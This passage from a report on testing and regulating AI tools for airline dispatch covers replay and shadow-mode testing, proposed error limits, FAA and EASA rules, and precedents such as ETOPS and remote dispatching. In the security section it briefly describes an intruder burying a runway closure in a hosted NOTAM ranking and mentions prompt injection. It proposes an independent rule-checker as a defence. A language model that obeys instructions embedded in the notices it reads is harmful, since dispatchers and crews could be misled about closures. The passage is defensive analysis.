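A replay feeds the tool the recorded data from a past day in the order it arrived. At each point, the test has to hide everything that came later, including corrected forecasts. Replaying the evening of Air Canada Flight 759 would show whether the tool rechecked the runway closure after the late takeoff. Replaying Alaska Airlines Flight 261 would show whether the tool ranked San Francisco above Los Angeles to avoid a delay.

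Famous accidents are less useful for testing language models, because a model has probably read the accident report during training and may recognise the case. The airline should therefore change the names, dates and airports. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so the air traffic control experiment ran every set-up three times. An airline could do the same and count a case as failed if any run fails.

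A replay also stops being realistic once the tool's choice differs from what happened. If the tool sends a flight to Austin that actually went to Houston, the recording doesn't show how long it would have waited for a gate in Austin.

Some dangerous conditions are too rare to appear in a few months of shadow mode, so engineers have to create them. NASA's reports contain many examples. *ASRS Dispatch Safety Issues* (Doyle and Hooey, 2019) describes an outage of more than eight hours in an airline's data link, during which position reports were wrong and dispatchers could not tell which flights were airborne. The airline did not ground any flights. In another case, the backup laptops failed along with the main system.

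Connell and Doyle describe two dispatchers at neighbouring desks who each added the same letter to the same flight number, so two aircraft used the same call sign on the Los Angeles frequencies. They also report that a new computer system bypassed the dispatcher and recommended a direct route to a crew, which took the aircraft more than 50 nautical miles from shore. A tester can reproduce all of these failures by freezing a data feed, duplicating a flight number or making the tool send a message to the wrong recipient.

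Rare cases can also shorten a test enormously, because each condition contributes to the overall error rate in proportion to how often it occurs:

*overall rate = sum of (share of flights in a condition × error rate in that condition).*

Suppose data outages affect 1 flight in 1,000. To keep failures during outages below 1 in 100,000 flights overall, the tool has to fail on fewer than 1 in 100 of the affected flights. By the rule of three, 300 simulated outages without a failure would show that. Encountering 300 outages in ordinary operations would take about 300,000 flights. Simulation can replace those flights only if the simulated outages resemble real ones and the 1 in 1,000 estimate is right. The calculation also leaves out conditions that nobody thought of, so an airline still needs shadow mode on ordinary days.

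Evaluations should report results separately for each condition. A tool that is excellent on calm days and poor in thunderstorms can have a good average, but an airline that saw the separate results could still use it on calm days.

### Proving a rule-checker correct

For programs that apply fixed rules, an airline can use formal verification as well as testing. Engineers write a precise specification, then produce a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program meets it for every possible input. For example, part of the specification for the alternate rule might be that the program must require an alternate if the forecast ceiling is below 2,000 feet at any time from one hour before arrival to one hour after. The proof would cover cases that tests might overlook, such as a flight that arrives just after midnight, when the date changes during the two-hour period.

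Verified code is still expensive to write, and companies rarely use it in production. Recent language models can speed up the work by drafting both the code and its proof from a specification. A checker for alternates and fuel looks like a good candidate for verification because it is small and its rules are already written down.

A proof does not show that the specification is right. Engineers who misread the regulation would prove that the program follows the wrong rule, and an old or mistaken forecast would still produce a bad plan. Littlewood and Strigini raised this objection in 1993. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. An airline should have dispatchers review the specification and still test the finished program on recorded flights, though the proof means it needs far fewer flights.

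### When the model changes

AI companies now replace their models every few months or faster, so a model can be replaced before a 200-day trial of it ends. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if the version tested is the version the claim is about. It adds that reusing evidence from older versions is probably infeasible for machine-learned components, because engineers cannot explain exactly what has changed in the model's behaviour.

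Statisticians have looked for ways to count part of the old evidence when conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, then calculated the lowest confidence in the car's safety consistent with their assumptions. In their example, 1,000 winter trials without failure were worth about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter trials helped less and less. At the same ratio, 200 days of shadow flights would be worth 24.

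That example is more favourable than a model update because the car's software stayed the same and only its surroundings changed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. An updated model may be better on average and still fail on notices that the old model handled.

An airline can recover much of the lost evidence if it has stored the inputs and the reviewers' verdicts from its shadow flights. A new version taking one second per flight could process 300,000 recorded flights in three and a half days. Reviewers would have to check only the flights where its answer differed from the old version's. If 1% differed, they would have 3,000 cases to review, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. The airline has to keep the recordings from the supplier, because a model trained on them would do better on the test than on new flights.

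When the model is updated, some of the evidence has to be gathered again. The recordings do not include new runways, new notice formats or weather since the last test, so the new version needs another period in shadow mode. If its advice looks different, dispatchers also need another trial, because better wording may make them less likely to notice a mistake. Evidence for unchanged parts, such as a rule-checker that has been proved correct, remains valid as long as the new model cannot alter them. This is a reason to keep the rules, the model and the data feeds in separate programs, and to bar the supplier from updating the model without notice.

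### Proposed evidence for each task

The table below is a proposal, not an industry standard. Each limit applies, at 95% confidence, to the serious errors the tool makes before anyone checks its work. The tool should also make no more serious errors than the airline's own dispatchers do on the same flights.

The limit for routes shows how an airline can choose such figures. If the tool makes a serious error on 1 flight in 10,000 and dispatchers miss half of those errors, a bad route gets through on 1 flight in 20,000. If the feared storm blocks 1 in 20 of those routes, the airline has one blocked route in 400,000 flights, or about one every nine months. That is one per million flight hours, within the range the FAA's scale allows for a major failure. The limit would be too loose if the airline expected dispatchers to miss nearly all the errors or the consequences to be catastrophic.

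An airline that has met a limit can still start with a few desks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for self-driving cars that ties each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a limited period ahead. Four of 40 desks would handle about 150 flights a day, so an undiscovered fault would reach a tenth as many flights as it would in a full launch.

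| Task | Proposed limit on serious errors | Smallest test, if the tool makes none | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 1 in 100,000 flights | 300,000 flights in shadow mode, or 200 days | Simulated feed failures, each with a timely warning |
| Checking legal limits | 1 in a million flights | 3 million recorded or generated flights, graded by a second program | Proof against a specification that dispatchers have reviewed |
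| Ranking notices | 1 in 1,000 critical notices | 3,000 separate critical notices | Fixed rules for closures, and a count of notices that people acted on |
| Flagging flights | 1 in 20 real problems | 60 real or replayed problems of each kind | False alarms on fewer than 2% of flights, and results from storm days |
| Drafting routes and fuel | 1 in 10,000 flights | 30,000 flights in shadow mode, or 20 days | 300 cases from separate storms, and a trial in which dispatchers see bad suggestions |
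| Routine messages | 1 in 10,000 messages | 30,000 messages | Figures copied from the database, and tests with duplicate flight numbers |
| Advising on diversions | 1 in 100 diversions | 300 diversions, or about 12 weeks | Blind comparison with dispatchers, and replays of past emergencies |
| Releasing flights and using emergency authority | None proposed | None | People keep these tasks |

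## What regulators require of AI tools

No US rule appears to require an airline to show how often a dispatch tool makes mistakes before dispatchers start using it. The FAA certifies software that is part of an aircraft, but dispatch software runs in an office. The agency oversees it indirectly, by holding the airline responsible for operational control and inspecting how the airline exercises it.

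An airline could put a neural network that warns of closed runways on its dispatchers' screens without any of the certification steps needed to build the same network into an airliner's displays. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must be certified again before it can use AI. The manufacturer would have to show that the system performs its intended function and that any failure is mitigated to an acceptable level. Engineers would have to check the software more rigorously if a failure could do more harm.

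This lighter treatment made sense when dispatch programs mostly did arithmetic that a dispatcher could repeat, but it is harder to justify for a tool whose mistakes dispatchers may not notice.

### Controls on the airline

An airline's manual must contain its procedures for dispatch and flight following. In its advisory document on operational control, the FAA also expects the manual to set out duties, lines of communication and ways to measure whether the procedures work. The document describes one accepted way to comply with the rules, and airlines may use others.

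In the same document, the FAA tells airlines to separate business management from operational control so that financial motives do not override safety. That guidance is about people, but a tool's settings can also put financial motives ahead of safety. If a commercial manager sets a heavy penalty for diversions in a route tool, the tool will recommend fewer diversions to every dispatcher, without anyone pressuring them. An airline could guard against this by letting only the managers responsible for operational control change such settings, and by recording each change.

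Operations specifications are the document in which the FAA states what a particular airline may do and under what conditions. Four of its numbered paragraphs matter most to dispatch software:

- A008 describes the airline's system of operational control or refers to the manual that does.
- A009 covers airport data.
- A010 covers weather information.
- A025 covers electronic signatures, records and manuals.

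The FAA must agree to any change in these paragraphs, which gives it a chance to examine a new tool. But the airline needs a change only if the tool makes the existing text wrong. If A008 just refers to a chapter of the manual, the airline may be able to revise that chapter without changing A008.

The rules on weather are stricter because the FAA must approve the source, and its proposal to reword them would keep that principle. A program that predicts storms itself is arguably a new source, unlike one that reorders approved reports, so an airline could not rely on the program's prediction alone to decide that a flight to Dallas needs no alternate. Dispatchers can still look at the prediction alongside the official forecast when they choose a route.

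Part 5 of the federal aviation rules requires scheduled airlines to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, assessing and controlling the risks, and checking that the controls work. Airlines must follow these steps when they introduce or revise a system. FAA Advisory Circular 120-92 gives guidance on how to do so. Of the regulatory controls in this section, Part 5 comes closest to requiring airlines to show that a tool works, but it lets them choose the evidence and decide how much risk to accept.

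FAA inspectors oversee all of this. According to the FAA's 2026 proposal on remote dispatching, they have a dedicated set of inspections for operational control, and when they approve a dispatch centre they check whether the airline has properly staffed, equipped and secured it.

### A NOTAM-ranking tool from purchase to update

Suppose an airline buys a tool that uses a language model to rank each flight's notices without deleting any. The supplier says it is 99% accurate.

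| Step | What the airline has to do | Must anyone see test data? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Nothing specific to dispatch | No |
| Risk assessment | Identify hazards and decide how to control them | No, the airline chooses its evidence |
| Manual | Describe how dispatchers use the ranked list | No |
| Operations specifications | Seek an amendment if A008 no longer fits | Only if the FAA asks |
| Training | Teach dispatchers the new procedure | No |
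| Daily use | Monitor whether the risk controls work | No, the airline chooses what to measure |
| Inspection | Answer the inspector's questions | Only if the inspector asks |
| New version of the model | Assess the change, if the supplier reports it | No |

The risk assessment is the best opportunity to catch a poor tool. Assessors commonly rate how severe a hazard is and how likely it is. If a tool is 99% accurate, they might rate a missed closure as severe but unlikely, because a 1% error rate sounds small and dispatchers can still scroll down the list of notices. But if only 2% of notices are critical, the tool could still miss half of them. A careful safety manager would ask for the miss rate on critical notices, but another could approve the tool without it and still have a complete file.

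The last step in the table is the easiest to overlook. Part 5 applies to revisions of existing systems, but if the supplier replaces the model without telling the airline, the airline won't know there is a change to assess.

The FAA handled another change in dispatching more strictly. From March 2020, it let a small number of airlines have dispatchers work from home during the pandemic. It gave its staff a list of factors to consider, decided case by case, and required each airline to show that dispatchers could do the work safely. Some of the authorisations had expiry dates, so the FAA could renew or end them. The agency knows of no accidents linked to the practice, but Congress banned it in 2024.

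The FAA could treat AI tools the same way by writing a tool's permitted use into A008, requiring the airline to submit its shadow-mode results, and letting the permission expire after a year or when the model changes. That would give inspectors a reason to look at the evidence without a new certification system for dispatch software. Inspectors would need some training to judge the statistics.

### The FAA's roadmap

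The FAA wrote its AI roadmap after an advisory committee recommended one in 2022 to reduce uncertainty among companies that wanted to put AI in aircraft. Its main purpose is to find ways to assure the safety of AI in aircraft and in-flight operations. The roadmap mentions dispatch once, in a list of activities that AI can support.

The FAA's usual method does not work well for AI. Engineers normally break down an aircraft's requirements into smaller ones until they can trace each piece of software to a requirement. They cannot do this with a neural network, because its thousands of weights come from training and none corresponds to a particular requirement.

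One alternative under study is to argue that the whole system has three properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. For the NOTAM tool, intent would mean that putting critical notices first is the right goal and that the airline has defined "critical" properly. Correctness would mean that the tool does put them first. Innocuity would mean that the tool causes no harm in other ways, such as by cutting off the end of a long notice. The FAA considers innocuity the hardest of the three to assure for AI.

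The roadmap has seven guiding principles:

- Use existing aviation safety rules wherever they are adequate.
- Concentrate on safety.
- Treat AI as a computer program, not a person.
- Distinguish "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service.
- Introduce AI in small steps.
- Gain experience on lower-risk uses first.
- Use standards agreed by industry.

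The principle of treating AI as a program mainly concerns responsibility. The FAA argues that when automation takes over people's work, responsibility shifts from the human operator to the system's designer. In dispatch, however, the law keeps it with the dispatcher, the captain and the airline. A dispatcher who accepts a tool's bad advice could lose their certificate, while the tool's supplier answers to the airline under the contract between them.

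The FAA expects each new version of a learned AI system to go through safety assurance before use. Applying this rule to dispatch would close the gap at the last step of the NOTAM example. It would also be expensive for a supplier that updates its model every month, unless the airline could test each version by replaying recorded flights.

Dispatch would suit the principle of starting with lower-risk uses, because dispatchers and captains can correct many errors before departure. The FAA instead suggests starting with experimental aircraft and small drones. It plans to learn from individual projects, negotiating the requirements with each company that applies to certify an AI system. An airline does not apply for certification when it buys a dispatch tool, so the FAA will not learn about dispatch tools this way.

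The FAA also wants research on "runtime assurance", in which a simpler program monitors the AI and keeps its output within limits. The agency asks why the simpler program should be only a backup if it can guarantee a safe result. The reason is fairly clear in dispatch, where a rule-checker can reject a route without enough fuel but cannot find a good route.

The FAA planned to draft two AI policy papers on aircraft by the end of 2024 and to publish positions on particular uses in early 2026. It gave no date for formal advisory documents. By mid-September 2026, the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* listed no rule on AI, and the remote-dispatching and weather-source rules were still proposals. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts of any kind on September 28, though the agency may already have issued some papers.

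Research has continued to focus on aircraft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, reviews ways to check AI for uses such as flight control and collision avoidance, and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify it. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) adopted an AI policy in August that applies to its own staff. The policy might cover an inspector who used AI to review an airline's manual, but not the airline's tools.

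### Europe's levels of automation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general requirements for AI first and leaving particular uses for later. It sorts AI systems into four levels by how they share work with people, and EASA (2026) summarised these levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. EASA has not classified dispatch tools, so the examples below are this report's judgement.

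| Level | What the AI does | Example in dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without dealing with a user or affecting decisions | Searching last year's flights for trends |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Ranking NOTAMs, fuel alerts, suggested routes |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Sending routine messages while a dispatcher supervises |
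| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Releasing flights before any dispatcher reviews them |

Flyways is at Level 1 on this scale because it only suggests routes. The automated releases that a union described at NetJets are closest to Level 3, although the pilot still had to accept each flight, which is an argument for Level 2.

The levels show who acts but not how much harm an error could do. A tool that makes a runway closure hard to find and one that suggests a route a minute too long are both at Level 1. The levels also don't show whether a person can realistically catch the mistakes. In the 1994 flight-planning experiment, the version that suggested a route unasked and the one that waited for a request would both have been at Level 1, as would a tool that only criticises the dispatcher's own plan.

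EASA accepts that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and it suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. It also proposes that tools should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk if people rely on their output in safety-related work without fully and independently verifying it. A tool whose output is verified this way may need no formal qualification.

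Under this test, a tool that ranks NOTAMs should be qualified if dispatchers rely on its ranking to skip notices. A dispatcher who reads only the first 20 of a flight's 100 notices saves most of the reading but relies on the tool for the other 80. Reading all 100 would verify the ranking but save little time. An airline therefore could not claim both that the tool needs no qualification because dispatchers check it and that it lets each dispatcher handle more flights because they read less.

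Route tools would only partly pass the test. A separate program can verify the fuel and the airspace restrictions, but there is no such check for a storm forecast before the flight. An airline might need to qualify the forecast but not the rest of the tool.

### Where the European rules stand

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes them as the first of two stages. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them (Levels 1 and 2). Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

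The proposal may not cover dispatch initially. According to EASA, its first aim is to support AI in the areas named in Article 108 of the EU's AI Act, and other areas may follow. Article 108 amends the parts of EU aviation law on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones, but not the part on airline operations.

EASA is also extending its technical guidance, which airlines can consult before any rules take effect. In June 2026 it released a draft (EASA, 2026) that covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The draft also adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Comments closed on August 12. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* puts work on trustworthy AI tools in a separate strand of the agency's plan for 2024 to 2027, and dispatch software might fit better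 there than with onboard systems.

Neither agency appears to have issued AI requirements specifically for dispatch. EASA has come closer with its *Regular update of the air operations rules*, which proposed standards for the duties, responsibilities and training of flight operations officers and dispatchers. Such training standards could one day include recognising an AI tool's errors.

In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to align how they approve advanced aviation technology. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) mentions automated flight decks, simulators and safety management systems, but not dispatch.

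### Industry standards

Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, covers software on aircraft. Companion standards cover airborne electronic hardware, the tools engineers use to write and test the software, and the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. The FAA considers the existing software and hardware guidance inadequate for learned AI because that guidance relies on tracing requirements.

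The standards bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are jointly developing a standard for learned AI. The FAA's roadmap gave no completion date for it. The FAA also proposed that industry write a standard for "black-box" validation, which would judge a system by its outputs without explaining how it works. The black-box standard would be more useful to airlines, because an airline that buys a dispatch tool usually sees only its inputs and outputs, but the FAA expected it to suit only some learned AI.

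An airline could borrow from these standards voluntarily, rating a dispatch tool by the worst harm an uncaught error would do, as manufacturers do for equipment, and requiring more evidence for a higher rating. Outside aviation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a general framework for managing AI risks. Such frameworks help an airline organise its questions, but it still has to set its own limit on missed closures.

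### Protecting the dispatch centre from intrusion

In 2024, Congress put one duty that affects AI tools into statute. Section 44748 of the U.S. Code requires airline dispatch centres, and the flight following centres that charter airlines use, to have physical security and cybersecurity protections against unauthorised access to the centre or its operations. The FAA decided that this part of the statute needs no new regulation, because it already lets the agency consider staffing, equipment and security when it certificates an airline, so neither the statute nor any regulation made under it lists the protections that an airline must have.

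The reference to a centre's operations matters for tools that an outside company hosts. An intruder could break into the supplier's server and move a runway closure from first place on the list to sixtieth, where dispatchers may no longer see it, without entering the dispatch centre or its network. The statute's wording plausibly covers this attack, in which case the airline would have to protect itself against a weakness in the supplier's computers.

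An airline can defend against this attack by keeping its fixed rules for closures in a small program of its own that takes notices directly from the FAA. If the supplier's list ranks a closure lower than the rules do, the program warns the dispatcher. The program also helps against prompt injection, in which a language model treats words in the text it reads as instructions. A program that looks only for the code for a closed runway does not follow instructions in the text.

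An intruder in a supplier's system is more dangerous if the system can send messages or amend releases, because the intruder may then be able to contact crews as well as mislead dispatchers. If the system only receives a copy of the airline's data, the intruder can mislead dispatchers but cannot contact crews. Moving a hosted tool from Level 1 to Level 2 therefore calls for better security as well as evidence of fewer errors.

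Section 44748 requires dispatchers to work from the airline's own centre but does not specify where the computers must be, so a supplier's remote data centre appears to be allowed. If an emergency disables the dispatch centre, dispatchers may work elsewhere for up to 14 days without the FAA's approval. The FAA advises airlines to consider secure, non-public internet access and proper communication equipment at the temporary site. A tool hosted by a supplier would be available there too, but moving the dispatchers would not help if the emergency was an attack on the supplier.

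The statute also requires the equipment needed for operational control to be in good repair. Today an airline could probably switch off a NOTAM-ranking tool and keep operating. If the airline later assigned dispatchers more flights than they could handle without the tool, the tool would arguably become necessary equipment, and a supplier outage could put the airline in breach.

EASA suggests that regulators ask what documents, audit access and test evidence they need to oversee an AI system. The supplier of a hosted tool holds much of that material, so the airline's contract should require the supplier to provide it and to report intrusions and model changes promptly.

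## Earlier aviation changes that depended on evidence

No regulator appears to require test data for a dispatch tool, but regulators have asked for evidence before other changes to airline safety margins. That evidence ranged from years of engine failure counts to a checklist for home offices.

### Twin-engine aircraft over the ocean

For decades, US airlines had to keep a twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes' flying time of an adequate airport, measured at its speed on one engine. The limit kept twins off many ocean routes. Airlines asked the FAA to relax it as engines became more reliable.

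According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency raised the limit on how many minutes twin-engine airplanes could be from a usable airport in steps. It allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes for North Pacific flights that had no usable airport within 180 minutes. The 2007 rule turned the agency's ETOPS guidance into regulation and allowed longer diversions in some remote regions.

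The main evidence was a count of engines that stopped in flight, taken over the previous 12 months:

*shutdown rate = engine shutdowns in flight ÷ hours run by all engines.*

Under the service-experience method in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, all aircraft in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine must normally have run their engines for a total of at least 250,000 hours. Their engine shutdown rate must also meet the limit for the permission sought. The last column below is a rough calculation for a ten-hour flight, assuming that engine failures are unrelated and that every diversion takes the longest time allowed.

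| Longest diversion | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that both engines stop |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10 million flights |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 42 million flights |
| Beyond 180 minutes (240 in this calculation) | 0.01 | 1 in 125 million flights |

In the middle row, one shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours means an engine stops on 1 in 2,500 ten-hour flights. The other engine then has about a 1 in 16,700 chance of failing during the next three hours, so the calculated chance of losing both on one flight is about 1 in 42 million. The allowed diversion time doubles between the top and bottom rows, but the required shutdown rate falls to a fifth, so the calculated risk goes down.

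The minimum of 250,000 hours is too short to prove these rates. By the rule of three, a fleet with no shutdowns in that time could only show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below 0.012 per 1,000 hours. Five shutdowns would give a measured rate of 0.02, but a fleet with a true rate of 0.042 would have five or fewer about one time in 20.

The FAA therefore requires more than a low shutdown rate. The manufacturer must investigate each shutdown and, in most cases, list a correction that prevents a recurrence. A test flight must show that the crew can divert safely with an engine out and other systems failing. After approval, the airframe and engine makers must report on reliability every month, under the FAA's *ETOPS reporting requirements*, and help airlines keep the worldwide shutdown rate within the limit.

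Each airline also has to qualify for its own approval. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline normally needed a year of flying under a 120-minute approval before it could apply for 180 minutes. Today the FAA's *Appendix P to Part 121* allows diversions beyond 240 minutes only for airlines with at least two years of flying under approvals of 180 minutes or more, including a year at 240. When an airline plans a flight that will be more than 180 minutes from an airport, it must tell the crew and explain why it chose the route.

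Twin-engine flights under these permissions grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Before 1985 the FAA considered 0.02 the best shutdown rate the industry could achieve, but the rate has since fallen to 0.01 or lower. The agency attributes the drop to design improvements and aggressive maintenance, which manufacturers introduced to keep their fleets under the limit.

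The shutdown rate did not capture every danger, however. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner landed without power in North America because its airline had not loaded enough fuel. In 2001 another landed without power on an island in the eastern Atlantic after a fuel leak that its crew had not detected. The multiplication in the table assumes that engines fail independently, but on each of these flights a single cause stopped both. In response, the 2007 rule required a low-fuel alert that sounds while the aircraft can still divert. A single bad forecast can likewise mislead both a dispatcher and a route tool.

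Airlines could also count dispatch results worldwide. An airline with 150 flights a day would need five and a half years to collect 300,000 flights in shadow mode. Ten such airlines using the same version of a tool could do it in 200 days if the supplier combined their results, although each would still need to check that the tool worked on its own routes.

Small airlines would need some protection from being judged on a single chance event. In the FAA's example, a fleet of 100 twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day could have seven engine shutdowns in a year and stay below 0.01, while a fleet of ten would exceed the limit after one. The FAA says it will not withdraw an airline's permission solely because of a high rate. It expects the airline to investigate and correct the cause, and intervenes if more shutdowns follow or the airline's own programme is at fault. Similarly, an airline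 whose tool misses a runway closure could investigate whether the tool misread one unusual notice or misreads whole categories of notice.

One part of the scheme does not transfer well to language models. For the Boeing 777, the FAA created a way to approve a new aircraft without the usual service record if it passed rigorous tests and its designers proved they had removed the faults found in earlier models. Under the current version, engineers take the test engine completely apart after the tests and inspect it. They cannot inspect a language model this way, so an airline has less reason to trust a new version before it has a record of its own.

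### Removing the flight engineer

Large airliners once carried a flight engineer, who monitored the fuel, electrical, hydraulic and pressurisation systems from a separate panel. As manufacturers automated that work, they designed new jets for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union, argued that safety required a third crew member. According to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*, airlines flew the first Boeing 737s with three crew members, partly because of union policy. Crew size therefore reflected labour agreements as well as the work in the cockpit.

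The dispute peaked in 1981 over the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, a new jet that the FAA had certified for two pilots. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that the government averted a walkout planned for March 2 by agreeing with the union to appoint a presidential task force. The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) took testimony at public hearings and reviewed the safety record, air traffic conditions and cockpit systems. In July it found that the FAA had been right to certify the DC-9-80 for two pilots, and that a third crew member would not be justified on the upcoming Boeing 757, Boeing 767 and Airbus A310. Two-pilot cockpits became standard as airlines retired their older aircraft.

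This evidence was less exact than a shutdown rate. Aircraft with two-person crews differed from those with three-person crews in age, size and routes, so their accident records could not isolate the effect of having a flight engineer. But airlines had flown smaller jets with two pilots since the 1960s, so the task force could draw on years of operations.

The decision also applied to particular aircraft whose designers had already removed most of the engineer's work, and older types kept their engineers. The same standard should apply to a dispatch centre. The airline would have to show which tasks its software has taken over at a given desk, because general progress in AI is not evidence about that desk.

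An outside panel helped because both sides had money at stake. Dispatchers' unions and suppliers of dispatch tools do too, so neither should make the final decision on whether a disputed answer the tool gave in shadow mode was a serious error. The judgments of reviewers chosen jointly by the airline and the union would be harder to dismiss.

The comparison is limited because two pilots remained to check each other after the flight engineer left. If an airline removed the dispatcher's agreement to a release, the captain would have no human check on the ground.

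### One pilot at the controls during cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise while the other rests. Long flights now carry three or four pilots so that two can always be at the controls, and the change would let airlines operate some of these flights with only two. EASA commissioned a study of whether such flights, which it calls extended minimum-crew operations, could be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls.

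EASA published the conclusions in 2025. The researchers found that equal safety could not be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpit designs. The hazards they identified include a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming incapacitated, a colleague being groggy after just waking, and the lack of a second person to catch mistakes. The study did not prove that the flights would be dangerous, but the burden of proof was on those who wanted the change.

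In a related American study, NASA's Langley Research Center and the FAA compared pilots in three crew configurations, starting with the normal two-pilot crew, to measure how much human pilots contribute to today's flights, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. ALPA opposes reduced crews outright in *A Gamble with Safety* (2024). Its members' jobs depend on the outcome, but the European study raised the same concern about losing a colleague's checks.

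Measuring what people contribute before removing them would be just as useful in dispatch. Accident reports record the errors that got through, but few airlines count the errors that dispatchers catch on an ordinary day. Airlines can get that count from shadow mode if reviewers also log every time a dispatcher corrects a captain, a maintenance entry or a forecast.

A dispatcher who looks at a flight only when an alert sounds is also like the resting pilot. If that dispatcher needed five extra minutes to understand the flight's situation before acting, an aircraft burning 6,000 pounds of fuel an hour would use another 500 pounds. An airline should time this delay in a simulator before it sets its alert thresholds.

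### Dispatching from home

The closest precedent comes from dispatch. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some airlines asked to let dispatchers work from home. The rules at the time did not expressly forbid it, but every airline's approved system was designed for dispatchers working in a dispatch centre.

*Operational Control Part 121 Air Carriers* (Malone, 2020), an FAA memo dated March 20, told inspectors how to assess airlines' plans for dispatchers to work from home. The airline had to document its plan using its own risk-management process and explain how home dispatchers would coordinate with maintenance controllers and each other. Inspectors were to consider the speed and security of the internet connection, the recording of radio calls, the number of monitors, back-up plans, restricted access to the room and a demonstration of the set-up. They also had to work out how the FAA could oversee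 someone in a private house.

The memo set no numerical standards, such as how quickly a home dispatcher had to answer a captain or how many lost connections were too many. The FAA says the memo followed a collaborative risk analysis, and that the risk of working from home was no greater than the risk of spreading the virus inside a dispatch centre. That comparison could justify the practice only while the virus remained a serious threat, and it did not establish that home dispatching was as safe as ordinary dispatching.

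The FAA gave its first permissions some months after the memo, to two regional airlines, SkyWest Airlines in June 2020 and Republic Airways in August, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2022). The first approval let no more than 20% of dispatchers work from home and expired after six months. Later ones allowed up to 60% on any shift, through March 2023. *Remote Dispatching is Unsafe Dispatching*, an April 2022 policy statement from the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of transport unions, gives the same percentages.

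Those figures were upper limits, and actual use was much lower. The Star-Advertiser's *While you're in the air, pilots' key partners may be working from home* (2022), a reprinted New York Times report, cites a Transport Workers Union estimate that about eight of Republic's more than 80 dispatchers worked from home on a typical day and handled about 150 flights. United Airlines also had permission but had not used it. The number of airlines involved is uncertain, because the FAA's 2026 proposal refers to four airlines whose staff worked from home in one passage and to only three that ever used the exception in another.

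#### The unions' objections and the airlines' replies

The Airline Dispatchers Federation objected within weeks. Its *Request to cease approval allowing CFR 14 Part 121 Dispatching from Home* (2020) argued that isolated dispatchers would lose the awareness that comes from the activity around them, get help more slowly and face more distractions. It added that some major airlines had looked into the idea and decided it could not be made safe enough.

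The unions also cited noise on the line to pilots, unreliable home internet, cyberattacks and the difficulty of random drug and alcohol tests. They complained that the FAA had not consulted dispatchers or shown that it had seriously analysed the risks. The Transport Workers Union (2025) called the practice a way for airlines to save money, and one of its officials objected that a dispatcher accused of a mistake while working at home would be harder to defend.

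Two incidents at Republic lent some support to these objections. On May 5, 2022, a pilot holding in bad weather and preparing to divert to Albany, New York, could not reach the assigned dispatcher, who was working from home, for about 30 minutes. Airlines must normally be able to reach an aircraft within four minutes. In the other, a dispatcher at the centre stayed on duty for more than 12 hours because the relief dispatcher's home internet was down.

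Republic and SkyWest defended their safety record in 2022. Republic said it had worked with its dispatchers and the FAA on procedures, training, back-ups and oversight that met strict safety requirements. SkyWest said remote work was a very small part of its dispatching and had protected staff during the pandemic. Some supporters argued that a small airline could spread the work more widely by hiring dispatchers who lived far from its offices. The FAA's acting administrator, Billy Nolen, wrote that the agency had investigated the union's two examples and found that Republic had complied with the rules on operational control. He said testing records contained no evidence that home dispatchers had escaped drug and alcohol tests.

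The committee's leaders were not satisfied. They noted that inspectors checked dispatchers' homes by video, that the FAA relied heavily on airlines' reports about themselves, and that it had last renewed the permissions when the official risk of infection around both dispatch centres was low.

#### The ban

Congress settled the dispute in May 2024 by adding a ban to the U.S. Code, with an exception for emergencies. In May 2026 the FAA proposed the matching regulation, which would also require an airline to report any use of another location within 24 hours. Comments closed on July 21, according to the FAA's list of recent rules. No airline appears to have published a reply to the proposal.

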